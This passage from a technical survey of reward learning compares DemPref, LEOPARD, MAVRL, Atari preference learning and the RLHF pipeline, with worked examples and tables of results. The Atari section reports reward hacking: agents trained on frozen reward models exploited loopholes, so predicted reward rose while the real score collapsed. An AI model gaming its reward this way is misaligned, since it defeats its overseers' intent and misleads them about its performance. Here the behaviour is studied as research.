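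One problem with the shortcut of leaving out the denominator is that the result depends on where each feature's zero is set. Suppose an engineer measures speed and clearance relative to the balanced run, so that its features are (0, 0). Every candidate then gives that run a return of 0, and the demonstration does not change the beliefs. If the features are measured relative to a run at (3, 3), the beliefs become 0.37, 0.37 and 0.25, and the customer who wants both is now the least likely. With the denominator, all these versions give 0.20, 0.36 and 0.44. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) likewise explains that, with a normalising constant, inference does not favour a reward just because it raises the return of every trajectory, and that shifting the features has no effect.

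The other fault is that more demonstrations can make the estimate worse. A customer who wants only clearance would demonstrate the balanced and cautious runs 47% of the time each and the fast run 6% of the time. These runs return 1.87 on average under the customer's own weights, but 2.10 under (0.7, 0.7). The shortcut favours whichever weights give the demonstrations the higher return, so after twenty typical demonstrations it would make (0.7, 0.7) about 90 times as likely as the true weights. If the balanced run later became unavailable, the courier would choose the fast run, which this customer likes least.

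*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) gives an example with a robot arm that can hold a cup at any angle from horizontal to vertical. One candidate reward favours horizontal and scores a horizontal cup at −5. The other favours vertical but scores a horizontal cup at about −1.6. A learner that omits the denominator therefore treats a demonstration of a horizontal cup as evidence for the reward that favours vertical, and it becomes more certain of that reward as the assumed rationality rises.

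They prove that a learner can ignore the denominator if it is the same for every candidate reward. For linear rewards with weights of length 1, they say this requires the features of the feasible runs to form a sphere around zero. That is slightly too strict, because a solid ball evenly filled with runs would also work. Real robots are unlikely to satisfy either condition.

A program can approximate the denominator by averaging over randomly sampled runs, or by using only the best run, which becomes accurate as the person approaches perfect rationality. Hoegerman and Losey prefer a third method, double Metropolis–Hastings, which simulates what a person with each proposed reward would demonstrate, so that the unknown denominators cancel. In their simulations and user studies, it recovered rewards more accurately than the other approximations. When $\beta_D$ is as small as 0.02 and features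 are of moderate size, measuring the features relative to the average feasible run takes less computation and should remove most of the error. Even with $\beta_D = 1$, this gives 0.26, 0.36 and 0.38 for the courier, much closer to the correct figures than the shortcut's.

### Choosing the next question

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so DemPref is *greedy*: it picks the best next question as if it were the last. Palan and colleagues used a rule called *volume removal* to decide which question is best. After an answer, the robot multiplies its belief in each candidate by the probability of that answer, and before rescaling, the total is less than 1. The rule picks the question with the largest expected loss. If $\bar P(q)$ is the probability of answer $q$ averaged over the belief, the expected loss is

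$$1 - \sum_{q} \bar P(q)^2.$$

With two options, this loss is largest when both answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues noticed that two identical runs always meet this condition, so the rule can recommend a question that teaches the robot nothing. The belief in each candidate falls by exactly half, which gives the maximum loss of 0.5, but rescaling then restores the original belief.

They replaced it with *information gain*, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. Uncertainty here means entropy, written $H$ and measured in bits: 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The gain from a question can be written as

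$$I(w; q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w)\big].$$

The first term measures how uncertain the robot is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain the person would be, averaged over the rewards they might have. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict. If the two runs are identical, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

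Here are the values for the courier after the demonstration, using the belief that includes the denominator:

| Question | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical runs | 0.500 | 0 |
| Fast or cautious | 0.499 | 0.35 |
| Balanced or fast | 0.445 | 0.16 |
| Balanced or cautious | 0.413 | 0.09 |

Both rules rank the real questions in the same order, but volume removal ranks the useless question above them all. Questions that compare nearly identical runs cause a similar problem, because they score almost as high as the useless one and people struggle to tell the runs apart.

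Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with the newer rule, information gain, on four simulated tasks, using 100 random rewards per task and a pool of 500,000 questions. Information gain led to faster learning on all four, including when simulated users could answer "about equal". That option reduced wrong answers under both rules, and it stops identical pairs from being the best choice under volume removal. In studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a physical robot arm, participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the resulting behaviour. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence for information gain.

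### When to stop asking

Questions take people's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost $c(Q)$ from each question's information gain. The robot stops asking when every question's gain is less than its cost. If the cost is 0.25 bits per question, the courier asks about fast and cautious, which has a gain of 0.35 bits. After the answer, the best available question has a gain of 0.19 bits, so the courier stops asking.

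They argue that this rule is optimal because later answers partly repeat earlier ones, so a list of questions is worth no more than the sum of what each would be worth if asked now. If every question is now worth less than its cost, any list of them must also be worth less than its total cost.

That holds for a list fixed in advance, but the rule can make a robot stop too early if it can decide after each answer whether to continue. Suppose only the first two candidates remain, with belief 0.95 in speed only and 0.05 in clearance only, and each question costs 0.15 bits. The best question, fast or cautious, is worth 0.145 bits, so a robot following the rule stops. But there is a 9% chance that the customer would prefer the cautious run, which would leave the belief close to even and make asking again worth 0.60 bits. A robot that asks once, and asks again only after that answer, gains 0.035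 bits on average after costs, compared with zero for stopping immediately.

In simulations, the rule ended the questioning close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest, so it seems a good rule of thumb, though not the optimal one.

### Why demonstrations come first

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a robot should collect demonstrations before choosing its questions. The argument is easiest to follow with one demonstration $D$ and one question.

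1. The total information about the weights is $I(w; D) + I(w; q \mid D)$: what the demonstration provides, plus what the answer adds to it. This sum is the same whichever the person gave first.
2. The robot has no influence on the demonstration, so the first term does not depend on the order.
3. A robot that asks after the demonstration can pick the question with the largest second term, given what it has just seen. A robot that asked earlier had to pick without knowing this. It may have picked the same question, but it can't have picked a better one.

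Starting with the demonstration therefore provides at least as much expected information as starting with the question. The two orders tie in the courier example, because "fast or cautious?" is the best question both before the demonstration and after any of the three possible demonstrations.

The proof requires the person's demonstration and answers to depend only on their reward and the options in front of them, which would fail if, say, watching the robot's suggestions changed how the person steers. The same questions must also be available at both times. And the robot must use the correct probabilities, including the denominator that DemPref leaves out, because otherwise $b_0$ is not the true conditional belief and the sum in step 1 does not apply to it. Even then, the theorem concerns expected information under the robot's model of people. If that model is wrong, the robot can become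 more certain while its belief moves away from the truth.

With several questions, step 3 also requires the robot to plan them together. A robot with the best plan could ignore the demonstration and ask what it would have asked anyway, so seeing the demonstration first cannot hurt it. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that a greedy robot has no such guarantee, although their proof treats greedily chosen questions as if they were the best set. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) explains that the best sequence may start with a modestly informative measurement that makes much better ones possible later, a trade that a greedy rule never makes.

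On four simulated tasks, they compared giving one demonstration before 15 questions with giving it afterwards, and repeated this for 100 random rewards. Estimates were consistently but only slightly better with the demonstration first. Leaving it out hurt the estimates much more than giving it last. They used a single demonstration because the difference between the two orders almost disappeared when they used more.

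In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022) let the robot choose what kind of feedback to request. Their program estimates the information gain from a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or a yes/no verdict, approximating the denominator from sampled runs, and requests the most informative. In the three simulated tasks that allowed demonstrations, it requested one first and then switched mostly to comparisons, much as DemPref does. When they penalized a demonstration four times as heavily as a yes/no verdict, the program requested many more verdicts, in one task from the start. On average it learned better than DemPref, but they tested it against a version of DemPref that used three demonstrations and the older volume-removal rule, so some of the advantage may come from better questions. All the answers came from simulated teachers.

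More recent methods also drop the assumption that the robot receives demonstrations passively. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requests whole demonstrations where they should be most informative, and guarantees that the resulting policy is probably close to optimal even when the demonstrator makes mistakes. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also chooses the state where the next demonstration starts. If a robot can choose its demonstrations, the theorem no longer settles whether demonstrations or comparisons should come first, because the answer to a comparison might show the robot which demonstration to request.

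### DemPref in experiments

Palan and colleagues first tested DemPref on three simulated tasks: driving on a highway (Driver), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and reaching for a goal with a Fetch robot arm while avoiding a block. A planner given the true reward produced the demonstrations, and simulated users answered questions chosen by volume removal. The researchers measured success by how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones in direction.

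| Task | Questions needed after one demonstration | Questions needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration thus replaced 10 to 25 questions. The exact figures are less certain than they look, because each condition had only eight runs and the last column lists 30 and 35 questions, while the experiment is described as having only 25 per run.

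Three demonstrations were better than one on Lunar Lander, and also on Driver for the first few questions. On Fetch, three were worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues' explanation is that Fetch is harder to control, so the demonstrations are poor, and several poor demonstrations make the robot confident about the wrong weights. The missing denominator may also have contributed, because the error it causes grows with every demonstration. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

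Another version of the method kept the demonstration as an extra option in every question and replaced it whenever the user preferred a new run. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In that case, on Driver, it took far more than 25 ordinary questions to match the results of 10 of these.

The main test with people used a physical Fetch arm and 15 participants who had never used the system. Each trained the robot once with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, using five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers chose these numbers so that both methods would learn about equally well from a simulated user. Participants steered the arm with a keyboard, then watched the robot perform in a changed version of the scene.

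They judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). In many cases the robot trained on demonstrations alone did not reach for the goal. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one test scene the block was closer than it had been in training.

Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.30). Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the program to generate each question, and one found it hard to work out what the options were meant to test. The comparison also favoured DemPref because the other method learned only from demonstrations, and controlling a robot arm with a keyboard produces poor ones. With better controls, the gap might well be smaller.

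### What has changed since

The most direct improvement on DemPref deals with features that people neglect while demonstrating. Someone who steers the courier with the aim of finishing quickly may ignore clearance. DemPref would treat the resulting runs as evidence about how much the person values clearance, and its first questions would go towards correcting that mistake. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tries to avoid the mistake. Its program uses each feature's variation across demonstrations to detect which ones the person neglected, and a language model picks out features irrelevant to the task. The program then keeps the belief about well-demonstrated features, discards what the demonstrations implied about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Because it chooses questions by information gain, it then asks about the neglected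 features without further instruction.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, the corrected belief improved reward over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. When one feature was neglected, this helped the simulated robot at first but later made it worse, because the robot can't learn how to trade off clearance against speed from answers about clearance alone.

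In a study with 12 people, the corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, though participants did not significantly prefer having them. These results are something of an upper bound, because the researchers told participants the goals, supplied the demonstrations themselves, and gave the program the correct list of neglected features. In ordinary use, the program would have to detect which features were neglected, and any error would carry over into the belief.

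*CRED* (2026) designs the environment as well as the runs, searching for settings in which a comparison would be most informative. This could help with the corridor problem from earlier, since the robot could ask about a run across an open square before it had to cross one.

Information gain also has a drawback, which *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes. The rule favours options that score equally under the robot's current estimate, even if they are all bad, so the robot's suggestions may not improve as the estimate does. Users may reasonably conclude that the robot isn't learning. The paper combines information gain with an evolutionary search for better behaviour so that users can see progress.

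A more basic objection is that information about the weights may not change what the robot should do. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) value a question by how much the answer is expected to improve the robot's next action, and have the robot ask it only if that improvement exceeds a threshold. In the courier example, the question about fast and cautious runs has an information gain of 0.35 bits. But if all three runs remain available, the balanced run has the highest expected return whichever answer the customer gives, so the question has no value by their measure. Information gain still makes sense if the robot will later face choices that nobody can list in advance.

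All of these methods except the last assume someone has already supplied a list of features or an equivalent description of each run. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) extends information gain to neural reward models by tracking uncertainty in only a small subspace of the network's parameters, but its method learns from comparisons alone.

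## Neural reward models trained on both kinds of data

Video games and robots that see through a camera have no short list of features, so researchers train a neural network that takes in the image and outputs a reward. The network has far too many parameters for DemPref's approach of representing beliefs with samples, so researchers usually search for one set of parameters that fits the data well.

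Comparisons are easy to use with a neural reward model, because the Bradley–Terry loss needs only the predicted returns of two clips. Demonstrations are harder, because the denominator of their likelihood covers every run the person could have produced and changes whenever the network does. One solution is to convert each demonstration into comparisons by labelling it as better than some run of the *agent*, the program in training. The other is to keep a separate likelihood for demonstrations but compute its denominator over a smaller set of runs.

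### Demonstrations as comparisons

Conversion is convenient, since one loss then handles everything. But nobody actually made the comparisons, and what they teach depends on the agent's runs.

Take the courier that differs only in pace, and a customer with $w = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. The program pairs each demonstration with a run by the agent, labels the demonstration the winner, and fits the Bradley–Terry model. Write $p$ for the demonstrator's probabilities and $q$ for the agent's. For any two runs $a$ and $b$, sometimes the demonstrator produces $a$ and the agent $b$, and sometimes the reverse. With unlimited data, the fitted difference in return is the logarithm of how much more often the first happens:

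$$\hat R(a) - \hat R(b) = \log \frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(b)\,q(a)}.$$

If the agent picks its pace at random, $q$ cancels and the estimate is $w = 1$, which is correct. If the agent imitates the customer perfectly, the estimate is 0. If the agent has become better than the customer and chooses with a coefficient of 3, it goes fast 95% of the time and the estimate is $1 - 3 = -2$, so the reward model penalises speed even though the customer wants it.

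Converted demonstrations therefore measure how the demonstrator differs from the agent. This difference is a good guide to the reward while the agent performs badly, but it becomes misleading once the agent performs well. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) paired demonstrations with random behaviour and found that this worked better than pairing them with mediocre runs, as the formula would suggest.

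### Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, built on work from the year before, in which Paul Christiano and colleagues had taught agents to play Atari games from comparisons alone. They added demonstrations with this protocol:

1. An expert plays the game, and the agent learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The agent plays, and an annotator compares pairs of clips from its play. Each clip has 25 steps and lasts about 1.7 seconds. The annotator can prefer one, call them equal, or say that they cannot be compared, in which case the program discards the pair.
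3. The program trains the reward model on these answers.
4. The agent studies the demonstrations again, now with rewards from the model.
5. The agent plays and learns from the predicted rewards, the annotator compares new clips, and the program updates the reward model. This step repeats 500 times.

The full schedule had 6,800 answers, which would take about nine hours at the researchers' assumed rate of 750 per hour. Smaller schedules had a half, a quarter or a sixth as many.

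In the basic version, the demonstrations train the agent but don't directly train the reward model. The agent first learns to imitate the expert, and throughout training it incurs a penalty whenever it fails to value the expert's action clearly above the others. An optional step also turns the demonstrations into comparisons for the reward model. The program pairs each clip from the first batch of questions with a random clip of the expert and labels the expert's clip the winner, so 500 answers from the annotator come with 1,000 automatic labels. The agent is already imitating the expert by then, and by the formula above, these labels would be worthless if it imitated perfectly. Imitation works badly in most Atari games, so the reward model can still learn from the labels.

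Ibarz and colleagues tested nine games, mostly with a simulated annotator that judged clips by the game's true score. For six of them, they give scores both with and without demonstrations, using the full schedule:

| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | With demonstrations and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
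| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Demonstrations helped in two games where the expert was far better than the agent. In three other games, the agent did better than the expert even without demonstrations. Adding them hurt in two of these, Enduro and Breakout, and made no difference in the third, Pong. Seaquest doesn't fit this pattern, but the agent never learned to surface for air there in any version. Breakout scores also varied a lot between runs. Ibarz and colleagues blame the harm in Enduro on the expert's poor play. In Breakout, the harm came from the automatic labels, because the expert never used the best tactic, tunneling behind the wall.

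The other three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, require long exploration before the agent scores any points, and demonstrations helped greatly in all three. In the last two, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress, because they never found any good behavior for the annotator to prefer. One demonstrated episode was often enough for a clear improvement, and across the games demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

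Adding comparisons to imitation improved the score in every game except Private Eye, where it lowered the score substantially unless the program also used automatic labels. In most pairs of clips from Private Eye, neither clip contains any points, so the annotator rates them equal and the reward model has little to learn from. Automatic labels, which rank the expert's clip higher, are crude but give the model some information to learn from.

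How strongly the agent should imitate the expert depended on the game. Phasing out the penalty for departing from the expert raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

They also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. Although these agents had a good reward model from the start, they did not do significantly better than under the normal protocol in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The frozen models were accurate for the play they had learned from, but the new agents played differently and found loopholes, so predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In the normal protocol, the annotator sees such behaviour soon after it appears and can mark it down.

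The protocol allows the expert and the annotator to be different people, and they were in the experiments with human annotators. A professional game tester supplied the demonstrations, and contractors answered the questions. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the contractors' answers led to clearly worse play than simulated answers did. This was partly because 5% to 10% of the contractors' answers were mistakes, and partly because the contractors had a different view of what mattered. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down deaths, which the score ignores, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. With automatic labels, a single reward model would have to fit the tester's play and the contractors' answers as if both came from one person.

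### Ranked demonstrations and LEOPARD

A reward model can also learn from comparisons between demonstrations, which avoids the assumption that the demonstrations are better than the agent's behavior. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, which turns a ranking of poor demonstrations into comparisons between random fragments of them. Agents trained on the learned reward often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses T-REX to train a surgical robot, which succeeded in five of seven trials on beef muscle.

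LEOPARD puts all these comparisons into one loss. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, describe feedback as a set of *partial orderings*, each of which ranks some runs above others and may leave some pairs unranked. For each run $\tau$, an ordering implies a choice from a menu of $\tau$ and everything ranked below it:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau' < \tau} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}.$$

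The loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, plus a penalty on abrupt changes in reward between steps. Each answer to a comparison becomes its own ordering of two clips, so the data can include contradictory answers. Good demonstrations rank above all the agent's runs. LEOPARD also accepts *negative demonstrations*, examples of what not to do, which rank below those runs. If someone has ranked the demonstrations, the loss uses that ranking too.

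Suppose the courier's owner supplies two good demonstrations, the first better than the second, and a recording of a bad run that clipped a pushchair. A candidate reward gives the good demonstrations returns of 2 and 1, the agent's run 0, and the bad run −1. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of choosing the first demonstration from all four runs is 0.64, the second from the remaining three 0.67, and the agent's run over the bad one 0.73. The loss is 1.16 without the smoothness penalty. Doubling all the returns keeps the order and lowers the loss to 0.41.

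Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss is below $\log 2$, or 0.69, the reward ranks every pair as the feedback does. This is because a reversed pair gives some run a probability of at most one half, which adds at least $\log 2$ to the loss. But the guarantee rarely applies with realistic amounts of data. A hundred comparisons, each predicted with probability 0.99, add up to a loss of 1.0. And if some answers are mistakes, a reward that agrees with all the answers also reproduces the mistakes.

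Giving each demonstration its own menu prevents a subtler failure. A simpler loss would require only that the chosen run be *some* demonstration. Suppose the two demonstrations have returns of 5 and −2, and the agent's run has a return of 0. The simpler loss is only 0.007 because the first demonstration's return is so high, even though the reward model ranks the second below the agent's run. If the agent has to pass through behaviour like the second demonstration to discover behaviour like the first, it will keep doing what it already does. In LEOPARD's loss, the second demonstration alone would add 2.1.

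LEOPARD still assumes that good demonstrations are better than anything the agent does, now or later in training. It keeps the agent's early, random runs in the comparison, which should reduce the problem of an agent outperforming the demonstrator. The experiments barely test this, because the demonstrations came from programs that were trained on the true reward and were presumably hard to outperform.

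Brown and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks: two walking robots (Half Cheetah and Ant), a spacecraft landing (Lunar Lander), and a small grid with a cliff (Cliff Walking). They compared it with two other methods. The first, AILP, combines comparisons with adversarial imitation, where a network learns to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's runs. The second does inverse reinforcement learning with a neural network and then fine-tunes on comparisons. The table shows average final scores on the true reward over 16 runs, using the best setting for each of the two other methods.

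| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILP, comparisons and good demonstrations | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| Pipeline, comparisons and good demonstrations | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
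| LEOPARD, good and negative demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD, all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

LEOPARD beat both competing methods by wide margins. The test favoured it in some respects. The researchers set the amount of feedback according to how much LEOPARD needed, only LEOPARD could use the rankings of demonstrations, and AILP ran without its own methods for exploring and choosing questions. The researchers also removed disastrous runs on Cliff Walking, but this helped the pipeline more, because it had 7 of 16 runs removed at its best setting, while LEOPARD had 2 removed. The margins are large enough that I expect most of the advantage would remain in a fairer test.

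The pipeline's first stage alone, trained on good demonstrations only and twice as many of them, scored 1,790, 849, −159 and 1,780 on the four tasks, better than the full pipeline on every one. These scores are consistent with Brown and colleagues' warning that a model trained in stages may forget what it could learn only from the demonstrations.

### Separate models or separate likelihoods

Another option is to train one reward model per kind of feedback and combine them afterwards. Metz and colleagues did this with six kinds of simulated feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, corrections and descriptions. They averaged the six predictions, or gave more weight to the more certain models. On Half Cheetah, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, another walking robot, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse.

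Averaging two separately trained reward models can lead to the wrong route, as the town with the park shows. Demonstrations there cannot rule out the shaped reward, which gives the main street −3 and the two park paths 1 and −3. Comparisons of single streets cannot rule out the shifted reward, which gives the same three streets −6, −4 and −4. The two models could learn exactly these rewards. Their average gives the main street −4.5 and the whole park route −5, so the courier takes the crowded main street, which the owner dislikes. Only the true reward fits both sources, so one model trained on both would have learned it.

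Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, therefore train a single model with a separate likelihood for each kind of feedback. For every step, a neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, so the model keeps a belief, like DemPref, but without a list of features. Training maximises

$$\sum_m \mathbb{E}_{R \sim q}\big[\log p_m(D_m \mid R)\big] - \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0) + \lambda_{\text{TD}}\, L_{\text{TD}}.$$

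Here $q$ is the belief, $D_m$ is the feedback of kind $m$, and $p_m$ is its likelihood. The second term keeps the belief close to the prior $p_0$. The third term ties the rewards to a second network, which estimates the best return available after each action.

The likelihoods are as follows:

- **Comparisons** follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- **Demonstrations** use the step-by-step version of the menu, in which the second network scores each action. This makes the denominator easy to compute.
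- **Ratings** depend on where a run's return, plus some noise, falls among a set of learned thresholds.
- **Stops** become more likely as the agent's mistakes add up. If $A$ is the accumulated shortfall from the best actions, with older mistakes counting less, the person stops the agent at the next step with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda A}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, that is 39% for a shortfall of 1 and 78% for a shortfall of 3.

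In a ten-by-ten grid world with traps, each kind of feedback left different parts of the reward uncertain. Demonstrations determined the reward along the expert's path but little elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but could lead the model to give high rewards to squares that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about the squares around it, and stops identified the dangerous squares but not where to go. The model trained on all the feedback learned a reward close to the true one.

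MAVRL also did better than averaging separately trained models. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward, averaging scored 94, 55 and 47 on three grid worlds and 60 on Lunar Lander. MAVRL with all four kinds of feedback scored 100, 100 and 95 on the grid worlds and 94 on Lunar Lander.

The rationality coefficients in the likelihoods still determine how much each source counts, although Baur and colleagues present this approach as removing the need to decide that. They tested what happens when the coefficients are wrong. When simulated demonstrators acted almost at random ($\beta = 0.1$) and the learner took them for experts ($\beta = 10$), the score with all four kinds of data fell from 100 to 38 on one grid, from 100 to 50 on another and from 95 to 73 on the third. Similar errors about comparisons, ratings or stops lowered the score by at most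 a tenth. Good data of other kinds can evidently make up for bad comparisons, but not for a bad demonstrator whom the learner trusts.

### What earlier methods actually did

Ibarz and colleagues used one reward model and one store of comparisons, to which their program sometimes added comparisons with automatic labels. In the MAVRL paper, Baur and colleagues incorrectly write that Ibarz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of feedback and combined the models afterwards. Elsewhere, the paper more accurately describes their use of demonstrations as a starting point for learning from comparisons.

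It wrongly makes the same claim about Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, BRIDGE, first imitates the expert from demonstrations, then draws a boundary around the imitation that should contain the expert's own policy, and learns one reward from comparisons between policies inside the boundary. The boundary shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows, so fewer mistakes remain possible during the comparisons. Macuglia and colleagues assume that the expert's policy is the best one by the standard used in the comparisons. If someone other than the expert makes the comparisons and wants something different, more demonstrations could exclude the policy that person would like best.

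Of the three works that Baur and colleagues cite for this approach, only the one by Metz and colleagues fits the description.

The LEOPARD paper makes a smaller mistake. It groups Ibarz and colleagues' Atari method with those that train a reward model on demonstrations and then fine-tune it on comparisons, but in the Atari method the agent, not the reward model, first learned from demonstrations. These experiments did not compare LEOPARD with the Atari method, so its better results than the demonstrations-then-comparisons pipeline do not show that it outperforms that method.

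### Do more kinds of feedback always help?

In theory, more data should not hurt on average. A learner with correct likelihoods and exact inference would, at worst, learn nothing from the extra feedback. The experiments show that real learners often fall short of this.

In MAVRL's main test, a combination received the full amount of each kind of feedback rather than a share of a fixed total. Scores use the same scale as before and can exceed 100 because the policy trained on the true reward is only approximately optimal.

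| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Both | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80 | 95 | 90 | 100 |
| Grid with traps | 78 | 47 | 77 | 95 |
| Acrobot | 74 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| CartPole | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 48 | 116 | 76 | 94 |

Combining demonstrations and comparisons clearly beat using the better of the two alone only on CartPole, by three points. Most of the other differences are small enough to be chance. On Lunar Lander, however, adding 256 comparisons to 32 demonstrations lowered the score from 116 to 76. The simulated people followed known choice models, so the likely causes are the approximate inference and the training of the final policy, not the feedback itself. On the grids, combining all four kinds of feedback did much better, which suggests that ratings and stops supplied what demonstrations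 and comparisons lacked. On the grid with a cliff, demonstrations and ratings alone reached 99.7.

The results change when the total amount of feedback is fixed, because adding one kind then means using less of another. Baur and colleagues repeated their test with 64 pieces of feedback per grid and used a program to search for the best way to divide them. All four kinds together scored 62, 53 and 46 on the three grids, while the best single kind scored 62, 70 and 75. On Lunar Lander, with 256 pieces, all four kinds scored 112, close to the 116 for demonstrations alone, but demonstrations and comparisons together scored only 94. In both versions of the test, Baur and colleagues also tuned the learner's settings by simulated performance, which would be hard to do with a real robot and no known reward.

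LEOPARD's mixtures also shared a budget. Replacing some good demonstrations with negative ones cut the score on Ant from 3,000 to 754, but raised it from 580 to 883 on Cliff Walking, where the main thing to learn is what to avoid. The paper's text describes the full mixture as best on Cliff Walking, but its final score there was 514, compared with 883 for good and negative demonstrations. Combining comparisons with good demonstrations did reasonably well on every task, but came first only on Half Cheetah, by a margin within the noise.

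These failures have different causes and need different remedies. In Enduro, the agent kept imitating an expert it had already surpassed, so the remedy is weaker imitation. In Private Eye, the comparisons carried almost no information, and a better choice of clips might have helped. With a fixed budget, it makes sense to start with the kind of feedback that is most informative about the task and add another when it provides information the first lacks. Metz and colleagues likewise found in preliminary experiments that selected combinations did better than all six kinds of feedback together.

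## Joint estimation from fixed datasets and in language models

Developers of language models usually start with two fixed datasets. One contains prompts with written answers, and the other contains pairs of answers with a judgment of which is better. Developers usually use the two datasets separately, although they could fit one reward to both.

### The usual sequence

Liu and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which has three steps:

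1. The language model learns to imitate the written answers.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns a reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from where it started.

The last step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

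where $\pi_0$ is the model from step 1, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from it, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$.

The reward model therefore learns nothing from the demonstrations, which affect only $\pi_0$. If the demonstrations include thousands of worked mathematics problems and the comparisons include almost none, the reward model has little data on what makes a good solution, and step 3 trains the language model on the resulting unreliable scores.

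Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, work out the policy this sequence produces when there are only a few options. A model that imitates demonstrations has an implicit reward, which is the reward that would make a Boltzmann chooser behave the same way. The final policy is the Boltzmann policy for the sum of that implicit reward and the reward learned from the comparisons.

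Suppose a courier can go at a normal or fast pace, and the customer has $w = 1$. The customer demonstrates the fast run 73% of the time, so the implicit rewards differ by 1. The comparisons also give a difference of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the final policy uses the sum of the two differences, 2, and goes fast 88% of the time. Counting the preference twice does no harm here because the customer wants the fast run.

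Learning from the two datasets in sequence does more harm when one is small. In an example from Li and colleagues, a person is indifferent between two options. Their 100 demonstrations split evenly, but their 10 comparisons happen to split 6 to 4. Learning in sequence gives a 60% chance of choosing the first option, the same as if there were no demonstrations. Pooling all 110 choices gives 56/110, or 51%. The standard error is about 0.05 for the pooled estimate and roughly 0.17 for the sequential one, which is slightly worse than using the 10 comparisons alone.

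### One reward for both datasets

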